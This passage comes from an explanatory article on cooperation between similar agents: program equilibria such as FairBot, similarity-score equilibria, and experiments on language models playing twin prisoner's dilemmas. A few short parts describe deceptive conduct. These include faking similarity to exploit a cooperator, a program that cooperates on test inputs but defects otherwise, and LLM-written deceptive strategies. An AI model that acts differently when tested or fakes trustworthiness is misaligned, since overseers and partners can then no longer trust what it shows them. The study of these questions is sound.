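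These limits don't prevent cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma. With the standard payoffs, the other player's cooperation adds 2 to the first player's payoff, whatever the first player does. Cooper and colleagues proved that private random numbers are enough in games like this, where each player's move contributes separately to the payoffs.

### Which programs need the other's code

The programs use different information about their opponents:

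| Program | What it needs | If the other player makes a harmless change to its text |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | The other program's exact text | It defects |
| FairBot, with or without a limit on proof length | Code that it can prove things about | It still cooperates if it can find a proof |
| ε-grounded FairBot | The ability to run the other program | It still cooperates |

Cooper and colleagues call a program "simulationist" if it uses its opponents' programs only by running them. It responds only to behaviour, so it doesn't need to read or analyse an opponent's code. It does need a program that behaves as the opponent does, and it must be able to choose that program's input.

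FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other, although one uses proof and the other simulation. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves this with Löb's theorem. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, the ε-grounded program does too, because it either cooperates immediately or copies FairBot. So if there is a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates, then it cooperates, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

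PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with them. The ε-grounded program sometimes cooperates with a defector, so PrudentBot must not require a proof that the program always defects against one. If ε is 0.05, for example, PrudentBot can require a 90% chance of defection but not 99%. The exact-copy program cannot cooperate with any of the others, because their texts differ from its own.

### When the simulation makes mistakes

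An agent with only an approximate model of its copy would have to run that model instead of the copy's actual program, and the model would sometimes give the wrong answer. None of the papers above covers the effect of these errors, but a short calculation gives an estimate of it.

Suppose two ε-grounded FairBots play each other, and at each level the program misreads the other's move with probability δ. Let p be the probability that a program cooperates. It cooperates immediately with probability ε. Otherwise, it cooperates if it correctly reads a cooperative move or misreads a defection:

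p = ε + (1 − ε)[(1 − δ)p + δ(1 − p)]

Solving for p gives:

p = (ε + (1 − ε)δ) / (1 − (1 − ε)(1 − 2δ))

Against a player that always defects, the program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)δ.

| ε | δ | Cooperation with a copy | Cooperation with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.24 |

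A 1% error rate leads to defection 14% of the time in the first row because the errors accumulate. With ε at 0.05, the average chain contains 19 simulations, and a mistake in any of them changes the program's final choice unless another mistake reverses it. As ε gets closer to zero, the chain gets longer and p approaches 1/2.

The errors reduce cooperation more if the program sometimes mistakes cooperation for defection but never the reverse. With ε and δ both at 0.05, it then cooperates with a copy only 51% of the time, instead of 67%.

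Raising ε shortens the chain but makes the program easier to exploit. With the standard payoffs and a 1% error rate, increasing ε from 0.05 to 0.20 raises the payoff against a copy from 1.86 to 1.96 but lowers the payoff against a defector from 0.94 to 0.79. The higher ε is therefore better only if the chance of facing a copy is above about 60%.

The incentive to cooperate persists at much higher error rates than cooperation itself does. A player who always cooperates, instead of always defecting, raises the noisy program's chance of cooperating by (1 − ε)(1 − 2δ). This increase is the Δ between them. If ε is 0.05, it stays above 1/2 as long as δ is below about 0.24, but at that error rate two copies of the program cooperate only 55% of the time. This is because the copies' moves depend on the whole chain of simulations, while the incentive depends on a single simulation of the player.

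Errors also break the equilibrium. With ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.01, a player facing the noisy program gets 1.98 by always cooperating and 1.86 by submitting the same program. But if the player switches to always cooperating, the other can exploit this by defecting.

### A CDT agent that might be the simulation

A CDT player can have a reason to submit a cooperative program, but a program that itself follows CDT seems to have no reason to cooperate once the game starts. Critch notes that a program benefits from cooperating because its source code lets the other program predict its cooperation, and this prediction can come before the program decides. In that case, the decision seems to come too late to cause the benefit.

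This changes if the agent thinks it might be a simulation that the other player is running. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers this idea for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor may simulate the agent to predict its choice. If the agent is the simulation, leaving the $1,000 behind causes the predictor to fill the opaque box.

We can apply the same idea to a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player runs the agent's program once and copies its move. If the agent is the real one, cooperating lowers its payoff by 1. If it is the simulation, cooperating makes the other player cooperate, which raises the real agent's payoff by 2. The agent should therefore cooperate if it thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that it is the simulation, as it does when it considers the two possibilities equally likely.

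This works only if the simulated agent can't tell that it is in a simulation and cares about what the real player gets. The other player must also actually simulate the agent. If Newcomb's predictor only examined the agent's DNA at birth, a CDT agent would still take both boxes. Similarly, a CDT agent would still defect against a copy that reasons in the same way but doesn't simulate it.

An approximate simulation weakens the argument. If the other player uses a crude model that leaves out the agent's reasoning, an agent that notices it is reasoning about the game can conclude that it is not the simulation.

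In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld described how a player can also have reason to cooperate with a program that always cooperates, because the encounter might be a simulation. Suppose the other player is equally likely to submit that program or a second one, which cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate with the first. Defecting against the first program gains 1 if the other player submitted it, but loses 2 if the other player submitted the second.

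### Proofs about large neural networks

FairBot's code is a short rule, so proofs about it can be short, but a large neural network has no such rule written into it. Cooper and colleagues say it may be difficult or impossible to prove things about what a large network will output, and Oesterheld expressed similar doubts to Filan. This is expert judgement rather than an established limit, but such proofs seem impractical for now.

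It is possible in principle to prove what a neural network outputs for a given input, because a record of every step in its calculation is a proof. But producing that record takes as long as running the network. If the network's calculation includes proving the other player's output in the same way, each player's calculation has to include the other's, which leads to an infinite regress.

Proving that two networks will make the same choice is much easier. If they have the same weights and input and neither uses randomness, they must produce the same output. The proof takes a few lines and does not depend on what happens inside the network. It would be enough for the program that only has to prove that if it cooperates, the other will too. But the proof fails if someone retrains one of the networks even slightly, because the two are then only near-copies.

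Critch and colleagues observe that FairBot gives designers a reason to make their programs easy to understand. A program with tangled code gets no reward for cooperating if FairBot cannot verify that it will. A designer who wanted a neural network to cooperate with FairBot might therefore wrap it in a simple program that makes the final choice.

An agent might also replace formal proof with informal judgement. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses large language models as approximate interpreters of other players' code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well such models predict what programs will do and had them write programs to play against one another. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative and others deceptive, so letting the models read each other's code was not enough to ensure cooperation.

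Löb's theorem applies to formal proofs, and it is unclear whether anything like it holds for players whose beliefs about each other are good but fall short of proof. Filan, who sees the work on proofs as a model of agents with good beliefs about each other, did not know whether it does. Critch and colleagues suggest that two institutions might reach cooperation in a way that resembles the proof-based case. Each would have a policy of cooperating once it knew the other would, and would let the other inspect its rules and staff. Signing a statement that predicts both will cooperate could then make the prediction true.

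Players may also see only part of each other's programs. Oesterheld gives the example of two people who each write a prompt for a language model. Each may know the other's prompt but not the model's weights, or may be unable to learn much from the weights. In a more extreme case, the players see only a score for how similar they are.

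## Cooperating on a measured degree of similarity

A player who sees only a similarity score has no code to run or prove things about. It can't work out the other player's move from the score, but it may learn how likely the other player is to reason as it does. The score is also a single number, whereas if two neural networks read each other's weights, at least one has to take in a network as large as itself.

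### Policies that respond to a difference signal

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which each player submits a policy to play the prisoner's dilemma on its behalf. Before moving, each policy receives a difference signal, a number that measures how different the two policies are, and uses it to choose a move or a probability for each move. The signal might come from a mediator who wants the players to cooperate, or the policies might be able to see that they came from the same code base.

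A threshold policy cooperates if the signal is at or below a set threshold, and defects otherwise. The natural measure of difference between two such policies is the distance between their thresholds. Oesterheld and colleagues add random noise to this distance, separately for each player.

Suppose the noise is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and both players submit a threshold of 1. The distance is 0, so neither signal exceeds 1 and both policies cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold by d, both signals rise by d, and the other policy cooperates with probability 1 − d. The player's own policy has a higher signal and a lower threshold, so it cooperates with probability 1 − 2d, or never if d is above 1/2. The table gives the results for the standard payoffs and for a game in which the other player's cooperation adds 3 to a player's payoff instead of 2.

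| Player's threshold (other's is 1) | Player cooperates | Other cooperates | Player's payoff, standard | Player's payoff, larger benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2 | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2 | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 0% | 25% | 1.5 | 1.75 |

Raising the threshold above 1 doesn't help either, because it makes the other policy defect more often while the player's own policy still always cooperates. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in both games, but only just with the standard payoffs, where a player who lowers its threshold to 0.75 loses nothing, although the other player's payoff falls from 2 to 1.25. The player breaks even because the other's cooperation falls half as fast as the player's own, which is exactly the boundary of the condition Δ > 1/2. With the larger benefit, any change of threshold makes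 the player worse off.

There are many other equilibria. The players can share any threshold between 0 and 1. At 0.5, for example, each cooperates half the time and gets 1.5. They can also both submit thresholds of 0 or less and always defect.

The amount of noise doesn't affect the results, because players facing noise ten times as large can use thresholds ten times as high. The shape of the noise does matter. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so no finite threshold guarantees cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that with this kind of noise and the standard payoffs, the shared threshold can't be above the most likely value of the noise, so each player cooperates at most half the time.

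Removing the noise can destroy an equilibrium. If both thresholds are 1 and there is no noise, one player can switch to 0.4. Both policies then receive a signal of 0.6, so that player's policy defects while the other still cooperates, and the player who switched gets 3. With the uniform noise, the same switch gives that player only 1.8. Without noise, players can still cooperate by submitting thresholds of 0, so that each policy cooperates only if the other's threshold is identical. With or without noise, the threshold has to be strict enough that a player can't become less cooperative without making the other more likely to defect.

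### What one number can achieve

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure of difference, players who see only how much their policies differ can support in equilibrium any outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can support by comparing their full code. It is enough for the signal to be 0 if both players submitted the intended policies and 1 otherwise. Each policy plays its part in the outcome when the signal is 0 and punishes the other player when it is 1.

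This theorem lets us choose the measure to suit the outcome, and the result may have little to do with similarity. One player might always cooperate while the other sometimes defects, as with programs that compare texts. To support this outcome, the measure has to score two policies that behave differently as similar, and it can score two exact copies as different.

A second theorem rules out such results in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where the players are in the same position and each move contributes separately to the payoffs. The similarity measure must treat both players alike and never rate a policy as closer to another policy than to its own copy. A player must also be able to appear as different as possible whatever move it makes. Then, if one equilibrium is at least as good for both players as every other, it gives them equal payoffs. More generally, for any equilibrium with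 unequal payoffs, there is another that is better for one player and no worse for the other. A measure that meets these conditions therefore narrows the choice of equilibrium in a way that full access to code does not.

### Training networks to use the signal

To test whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation, Oesterheld and colleagues built a one-shot dilemma in which the act of cooperating is itself hard to learn. Cooperation and defection are two fixed functions that each turn ten numbers into three. A policy is a small network with 8,964 parameters that takes in the ten numbers and the difference signal, then outputs three numbers. Outputs close to those of the cooperative function help the other player, while outputs close to those of the defecting function help the network's own player. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate fully and −5 if both defect fully. A player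 gains five times as much from the other's cooperation as it loses by cooperating, so the incentive to cooperate with a similar player is much stronger than with the standard payoffs.

The signal was the average distance between the two networks' outputs on 50 test inputs, plus noise. In training, the networks took turns adjusting their parameters to do better against the other's current version.

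Starting from random parameters, the networks learned to defect. Over 26 runs, their average payoff was −5.26, and at least one player got less than −5 in every run. Cooperating only with similar policies is the best reply to a policy that does the same. But if the other network doesn't respond to the signal in this way, the best reply is to defect. A random network is very unlikely to respond in this way, so at the start of training, defecting is very likely the best reply for both networks.

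The researchers therefore first trained each network separately, using a method they call "Cooperate against Copies and Defect against Random". For 100 steps, each network learned to do well against an exact copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. In all 28 runs, the resulting networks cooperated when the signal was low and moved towards defection as it rose.

When these networks trained against each other, 26 of the 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff across all runs was −2.77, a little more than halfway from full defection to full cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by 0.04 on average, as the theorem about equal payoffs suggests. The researchers then made 10,000 small random changes to each final network. In all but one of the successful runs, none of these changes improved a network's payoff, so the networks seem to have reached at least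 a local equilibrium.

Still, the networks had cooperated almost fully after the first stage and then quickly unlearned some of that cooperation. The first stage also taught them to distinguish copies from random networks, which may not prepare them for an opponent trained to exploit them.

Another method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, adjusts each network by taking into account how the change will affect what the other learns next. It sometimes led to cooperation without the first stage, but much less reliably. The researchers tried 128 combinations of settings and repeated the most promising ones. With the best combination, both players ended this training better off than under mutual defection in 12 of 20 runs, but the improvement had lasted for the final 5,000 steps in only 5 of those 12.

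### When the other player may switch too

Kundu and colleagues make similarity part of the definition of equilibrium. Both players start with the same strategy. A player who considers switching to another strategy assumes that the other player will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep the original strategy. (In this section, b no longer means the probability that the other player cooperates if this one defects.) The original strategy is a similarity equilibrium if no switch would raise a player's expected payoff.

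Suppose both players cooperate, with the standard payoffs. A player who switches to defection expects the other to switch too with probability b, for a payoff of 1, and otherwise to keep cooperating, for a payoff of 3. The expected payoff from switching is b + 3(1 − b), or 3 − 2b. If b is at least 1/2, this is no more than the 2 each player gets from mutual cooperation, so mutual cooperation is stable.

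If both players defect instead, switching to cooperation gives 2 with probability b and 0 otherwise. When b is above 1/2, the expected payoff of 2b is greater than the 1 from continuing to defect, so mutual defection is unstable. Mutual cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium when b is above 1/2, and mutual defection is the only one when b is below 1/2. When b is exactly 1/2, any strategy the players share is an equilibrium, including any random mixture of the two moves.

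Whichever move the players start from, b equals the choice correlation Δ, which is why the thresholds agree and a rough estimate of b is again enough.

Cooperation doesn't always appear so suddenly. The other common payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If we apply the same definition to them and let the players randomise, both defect when b is below 1/4 and both cooperate when it is above 2/3. In between, each cooperates with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b), which is 2/3 when b is 1/2. A small error in b then changes how often the players cooperate, but doesn't switch them from always defecting to always cooperating.

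When b is 0, a similarity equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. When b is 1, the players must choose the strategy that is best for them if everyone uses it, as Hofstadter's superrational players do.

Kundu and colleagues also proved a bound for values of b close to 1. In a game with n players, let R be the difference between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. In any similarity equilibrium, a player gets at most R(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) less than the best shared strategy would give. This is because when a player switches strategy, all the others join the switch with probability bⁿ⁻¹, and if some don't, the player loses at most R compared with a switch that everyone joins.

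For two players with the standard payoffs, R is 3, so if b is 0.95 the shortfall is at most 0.15. This bound is loose, since the actual shortfall is 0 whenever b is above 1/2. It gets weaker as the number of players grows, and with ten players and the same b, it is 37% of R.

### More players and missing equilibria

More players can make cooperation harder, but not as much as the bound might suggest. In a public goods game, each of n players either keeps one unit or contributes it to a common pool. The pool grows by a factor α, which is more than 1 but less than n, and the players share it equally. If b is above (n − α)/(α(n − 1)), everyone contributes in the only similarity equilibrium. When α is 1.5, this threshold is 1/3 for two players, 1/2 for three and about 0.63 for ten, and it stays below 2/3 for any number of players. In a large group, the chance that everyone joins a switch is tiny,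 but a player benefits from each person who joins, so switching can be worthwhile even if some don't.

The players may also resemble one another to different degrees. With three players and the same α, full contribution is stable if each player's values of b for the other two add up to at least 1. A player meets this condition if it is sure that one of the others would switch with it, even if the third would not.

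Kundu and colleagues proved that every two-player game with two moves has a similarity equilibrium, as long as the players are in the same position and agree on b. With three moves, there may be none. Their example is rock, paper, scissors with payoffs of 1 for a tie, 2 for a win and −2 for a loss. If both players choose rock, one who switches to paper expects 2(1 − b) + b, or 2 − b, which is more than the 1 from a tie for any b below 1. The same applies to the other two moves.

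Random mixtures are not equilibria either. If both players choose each move a third of the time, they get 1/3 on average. A player who instead settles on one move expects the other to settle on it too with probability b. This makes ties more common and raises the player's payoff. The game therefore has no similarity equilibrium for any b strictly between 0 and 1, even if the players are almost exact copies.

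The Traveler's Dilemma, a relative of the prisoner's dilemma, has a similar gap. Suppose two sellers each name a whole-number price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each seller gets that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus $2, and the other gets the lower price minus $2. If b is below 1/2, undercutting by $1 is profitable at every price above $2. If b is above 2/5, a seller at $2 does better by jumping to $5, since the other may follow. No price is therefore stable when b is between 2/5 and 1/2. When b is above 2/3, the only equilibrium is for both sellers to charge $5.

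### Whether the players create the similarity

The difference signal and the parameter b describe different kinds of similarity. Suppose an outside body announces that two players are 95% alike, whatever policies they submit. Both players still defect in the difference-signal game, because Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a constant signal leaves only the equilibria of the original game. But if the players take 0.95 as their value of b, mutual cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium.

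The announcement has no effect in the first case because cooperation depends on how the signal would change if a player submitted a different policy. A player who makes its policy less cooperative causes the other policy to receive a higher signal and defect more often. As in a program game, this gives even a CDT player a reason to cooperate. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the dispute between decision theories by asking what the designers of the policies should do, since the designers are in an ordinary strategic situation.

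A similarity equilibrium depends instead on each player's belief that the other would switch with it, and that belief gives a CDT player no reason to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that the concept requires some sympathy with EDT. They propose it mainly as a description of how some agents decide, and do not expect to settle whether an ideally rational agent would decide that way.

### What a score has to measure

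A score can justify a high value of b only if it is evidence about how the other player will decide in this game. Kundu and colleagues compared language models on tests of moral judgement, personality, decision theory and expert knowledge, usually by counting how often two models gave the same answer. These tests could give very different scores for the same pair of models. Two models might reason differently about the dilemma even if both know a lot of mathematics, or similarly even if they disagree about mathematics.

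Chance agreement can also inflate a score. Models that answered at random would agree about half the time on the two-option moral questions and about a quarter of the time on the four-option personality test. A score of 60% is therefore much weaker evidence of similarity on the moral questions than on the personality test.

Even a score that measures exactly the relevant kind of similarity needs a clear definition. "60% similar" could mean a 60% chance that the other player shares one's reasoning or a 60% chance that it makes the same move. With the standard payoffs, only the first is enough for cooperation.

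The most relevant way to measure similarity is with the game itself. Kundu and colleagues asked each model how it would play at every similarity score from 0% to 100%, then compared the answers. This reveals more than a record of past moves, because it shows how each player's choice would change with how similar it thinks the other is. But it doesn't show whether the players have the same reasons for their choices. Two programs that always defect would get a perfect similarity score, although neither considers the other at all.

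As a control, the researchers also included scores based on coin tosses and dice rolls, which had nothing to do with the models. Such a score should not affect b, but some language models cooperated because of it. According to Kundu and colleagues, later work by Meulemans and others needs no separate score because it lets language models infer similarity from records of earlier play. These records give the players more evidence, but the players may also use them to predict each other's moves directly.

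### Faked similarity

A player might try to obtain a high similarity score and then defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* shows when this would make cooperation impossible. Suppose each player can replace any program with one that makes whichever move the player wants but looks the same to the other player. Then the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises its choice of program are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both players defect. The threshold policies avoid this problem because a player can't lower its threshold without changing the signal.

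Scores from tests are more vulnerable. If the other player sees only how a program behaves on certain test inputs, the program can cooperate on those and defect on all others. Tests can discourage this only if the program can't tell the real game from a test.

Tags that anyone can adopt are no better. Suppose each player submits a policy and a tag, which is a number from 1 to 100, and each policy sees the other player's tag. A policy might cooperate only with players who have its own tag, but a defector can choose that tag too. Oesterheld and colleagues note that both players therefore defect in every Nash equilibrium. In simulations of evolving populations, cooperation can survive for a while among players with the same tag, until defectors with that tag appear and take over. By then, another group may have begun to cooperate under a new tag.

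Biologists call a similar idea the green beard effect. A gene might give its carriers a green beard and make them help anyone else who has one. This works as long as nobody without the gene can grow the beard.

Players can tolerate some faking if it often fails. Suppose a player who always defects can pass as similar with probability f, and the other player cooperates only when fooled. With the standard payoffs, faking is better than honest cooperation only if f is above 1/2, for the same reason that defecting against the ε-grounded FairBot is better than cooperating only if ε is above 1/2. With the payoffs from the neural network experiment, f would have to be above 0.8, because the faker loses much more when the faking fails.

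A player who receives a high score also has to allow for it being false. As with other doubts about who the other player is, the player does this by multiplying b by the probability that the score is genuine.

Programs that receive richer information face the same risk. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* describes a version of FairBot that receives probabilities for the programs it might be facing. This version adds up the probabilities of the programs it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total is high enough. In experiments with a small library of programs, more informative signals about the opponent generally allowed more cooperation. But unlike the original FairBot, this version can be exploited, because the probabilities may be misleading even when all its proofs are correct.

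Exact copies can't exploit each other by faking. If one decides to fake similarity and defect, the other does the same, and both get 1 instead of 2. An EDT player that is sure it faces a copy therefore has no reason to fake. The player can be exploited, however, by opponents that resemble it on everything the score measures but differ in their willingness to cheat.

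## What language-model agents do when the other player is a copy

Many people run agents on the same few language models, so copies already meet in practice. Researchers can therefore use experiments to study how agents with rough self-models treat players like themselves. An agent that cooperates in these experiments may be reasoning that a similar player will choose as it does, but it may also be repeating a habit learned from human writing or following a hint in its prompt.

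Two instances of a model with the same prompt are usually only near-copies, because each draws its words at random from the probabilities it calculates. If two instances each cooperate 70% of the time and draw independently, they make the same choice in only 58% of games (0.7² + 0.3²), and anyone who already knew the 70% rate would learn nothing about one instance's choice from the other's.

### How well language models predict themselves

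A model may predict itself well only because it has learned from records of its behavior that anyone could use. Researchers test for this by comparing the model with an outsider given the same records. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical prompts, including details such as an answer's second character. Other models trained on the same facts predicted those answers less well. The researchers concluded that the models had privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

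*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the outsider is also a different model. It may have had different training data or learn in a different way, which alone could make it worse at predicting the first model. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes work that supports this objection. In that work, models were better at predicting models more similar to themselves, and being the same model gave no further advantage. If that holds, a model could predict a near-copy almost as well as it predicts itself.

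Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could predict its answer by simulating the calculation that would produce it. They don't count this as introspection in the strong sense, which requires a model to represent its own internal states. A player in the twin prisoner's dilemma doesn't need strong introspection, since it could learn just as much about its copy by simulating its own decision.

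Later tests give conflicting results on whether models have privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to judge claims about their own and each other's behaviour. Both improved greatly, but each model became as good at judging the other as the other was at judging itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found evidence of privileged access using a different method. It compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by models from other families that had given the same answers. A model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other model was stronger.

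In a much larger test, Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how 12 models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) behaved in nine evaluations, then had each model predict its own rates. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back, with a separate rate for each academic subject. They then calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual rates across situations, where 1 would mean the predictions tracked the differences perfectly and 0 would mean no relationship.

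| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, from a record of its past behaviour | 0.19 |
| A separate model's answer, from the same record | 0.28 |
| Its answer about itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
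| Its answer about AI agents in general, from the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, from the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models seem to have predicted fairly well how AI assistants behave in general, but hardly at all how they themselves differed from other assistants. Even when a model was given the exact questions, its answers fitted its own behaviour only slightly better than other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). The most advanced models were not detectably better at describing themselves, though the data could not rule out a small improvement. Models also estimated a rate of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general.

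Blandfort and Pawar trained each of four models on a record of its own behaviour. They found that this could improve the models' predictions of their behaviour, but it also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described each model as it was before the training.

None of the nine evaluations was a prisoner's dilemma. A model that predicts its own move poorly can still cooperate with a copy, but it needs some way to tell a copy from an unrelated AI system. General knowledge about AI assistants doesn't provide one, because it applies equally to both.

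### Cooperation when nobody mentions similarity

Language models differ widely in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and recorded more than 800,000 decisions. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate for OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations, while the rate for Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Affonso attributes these differences to how the companies train their models.

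Changes this large make it hard to believe that every capable reasoner works out whether to cooperate in the same way. *More at Stake* (2026) found that cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma also depended on the language of the prompt and the size of the payoffs. With no payoff above 1, all five models cooperated more when assigned a selfish character than when assigned a cooperative one. At larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when assigned the cooperative character.

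More reasoning can reduce cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to reason at length contributed less in public goods games than other models. We would expect this if cooperation were partly a habit that models drop when they calculate their own best move. Two copies with the same cooperative habit would often cooperate, but neither would do so because the other was a copy.

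### Cooperation at different similarity scores

Kundu and colleagues tested whether telling a model how similar the other player is to it changes what it does. They gave nine models the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs and told them to maximise their own points. They also told each model that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own, that this percentage described how alike the two were in reasoning about the same strategic problem, and that the other agent had the same information. The researchers varied the percentage from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 and collected ten responses from each model at each step. The percentages were invented, so the models were responding only to the number and the description.

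| Model | Similarity not mentioned | Response to a rising score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Defects | Switches sharply to full cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Defects | Moves to full cooperation over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Defects | Moves to full cooperation |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defects | Cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then less, down to never |
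| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects | Always defects |
| GPT-4o | Randomises | Cooperates slightly more often |

The six models in the first three rows all defected at a score of 0% and reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. The same models defected almost every time when the prompt did not mention similarity, so a general habit of cooperating cannot explain their cooperation at higher scores.

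The range may reflect two readings of the score. A model that took it as the chance of shared reasoning would switch at the first step above 50%, while one that took it as the chance of the same move would switch at 80%. An early version of the prompt gave only the percentage by which the two players were similar, and models read that score in at least three incompatible ways. Kundu and colleagues rewrote the prompt until one reading dominated.

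The strongest evidence of reasoning comes from changing the payoffs. When Kundu and colleagues multiplied every payoff by 3 or 10, the models behaved much as before, as they should if they were comparing expected payoffs. Raising the benefit of the other player's cooperation from 2 to 5 or 9, while keeping the cost of cooperating at 1, lowers the threshold for cooperation to about 20% or 11%. With these payoffs, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time once the score reached a level between 10% and 30%. This shift would be hard to explain if the models were only responding to high-sounding scores.

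Greater reasoning effort also brought Gemini closer to the calculation. It moved gradually from defection to cooperation when Kundu and colleagues set its reasoning effort low, but switched sharply near 50% when they set it high. This fits the finding that reasoning models contribute less to public goods, because a model that calculates more carefully may defect against a stranger and still cooperate with a similar player.

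Other results are harder to explain as calculation. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt mentioned only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. They may have guessed that the score was high, or taken the mention of similarity as a hint. Wording also mattered when the information was the same. When the prompt described a 70% similar player as "30% different", DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. Gemma cooperated only if the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku always defected.

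The models also cooperated less in a larger group. In a public goods game with three players, DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku never contributed at all. Kundu and colleagues note that if each of the other players is 50% similar, the chance that both will match a decision to contribute is only 25%. But contributing can be worthwhile even if only one matches it. At a similarity score of 60%, contributing is already worth 0.1 more than not contributing, so models that held back at high scores were probably not comparing all the possible outcomes.

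### What the models wrote while reasoning

Kundu and colleagues used another language model to look for 17 kinds of justification in the models' written reasoning. Maximising one's own payoff was an important justification for every model at every score. Concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent, which suggests that the models were not cooperating out of kindness. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, reaching 96% of responses in some cases.

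In one response at 60%, Gemini used the calculation for a partial copy. It assumed a 60% chance that the other player would make the same choice and left open what that player would do otherwise. It found that cooperating was worth 0.2 more whatever the other player's independent strategy was.

GPT 5.4 mini drew a different conclusion from the same premise. At a score of 100%, it argued that defection was better whichever move the other player made, that the other player would reason the same way, and that both would therefore defect. It correctly predicted what an exact copy would do. But it chose defection by treating the other player's move as fixed, as a CDT player does, and used the similarity only afterwards to predict that the other player would do the same.

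Claude Haiku seems to have used both arguments. In one response at 80%, it calculated 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, which are the expected payoffs if the other player makes the same move 80% of the time. In another, it argued that two rational players would both see that defection was dominant, and it argued this again at 100%. Perhaps describing the other player as identical prompts the model to work out what "we" will both do, while describing it as 80% similar prompts the model to calculate with probabilities. This explanation is tentative because there were only ten responses at each score.

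Similar models can also reach opposite decisions when cooperating and defecting have the same expected payoff. Kimi calculated that this was the case at a score of 50%. In one response it then cooperated, to make mutual cooperation as likely as possible. In another it defected, because defection was safer if the score was slightly wrong. If two instances of Kimi met at this score, one could exploit the other, even though both had done the same calculation correctly.

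A model's written reasoning does not always show what caused its decision. A model may produce a familiar argument about superrationality because its training data contains many such arguments. The experiments with different payoffs are more convincing, because changing the payoffs changed the right answer and several models changed their choices accordingly.

### Scores that have nothing to do with the game

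In another experiment, Kundu and colleagues told the models which of ten sources the score came from. The sources ranged from the models' choices in the dilemma itself to a test of career interests. The prompt described the tests and told the models to think hard about how relevant the chosen test was.

The source of the similarity score made little difference. The models began cooperating at slightly lower scores when the score was based on the dilemma itself, decision theory or expert knowledge, but they treated a shared interest in driving buses much as they treated a shared approach to strategic problems. Claude Haiku had stopped cooperating at very high scores when the prompt gave no source, but when the prompt gave one, it cooperated at a high rate from 60% upwards.

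Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the control scores, which came from coin tosses and dice rolls, as noise. Even so, when the score was 100%, DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Gemini and Claude Haiku responded to the random scores much as they did to the other scores.

These models appear to calculate sensibly from a number without checking whether they have any reason to rely on it. This is partly because the prompt states, after describing each source, that the other agent's decision-making is similar to the model's own. A model could accept this statement even if the coin tosses gave no reason to believe it.

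### Models that judge similarity for themselves

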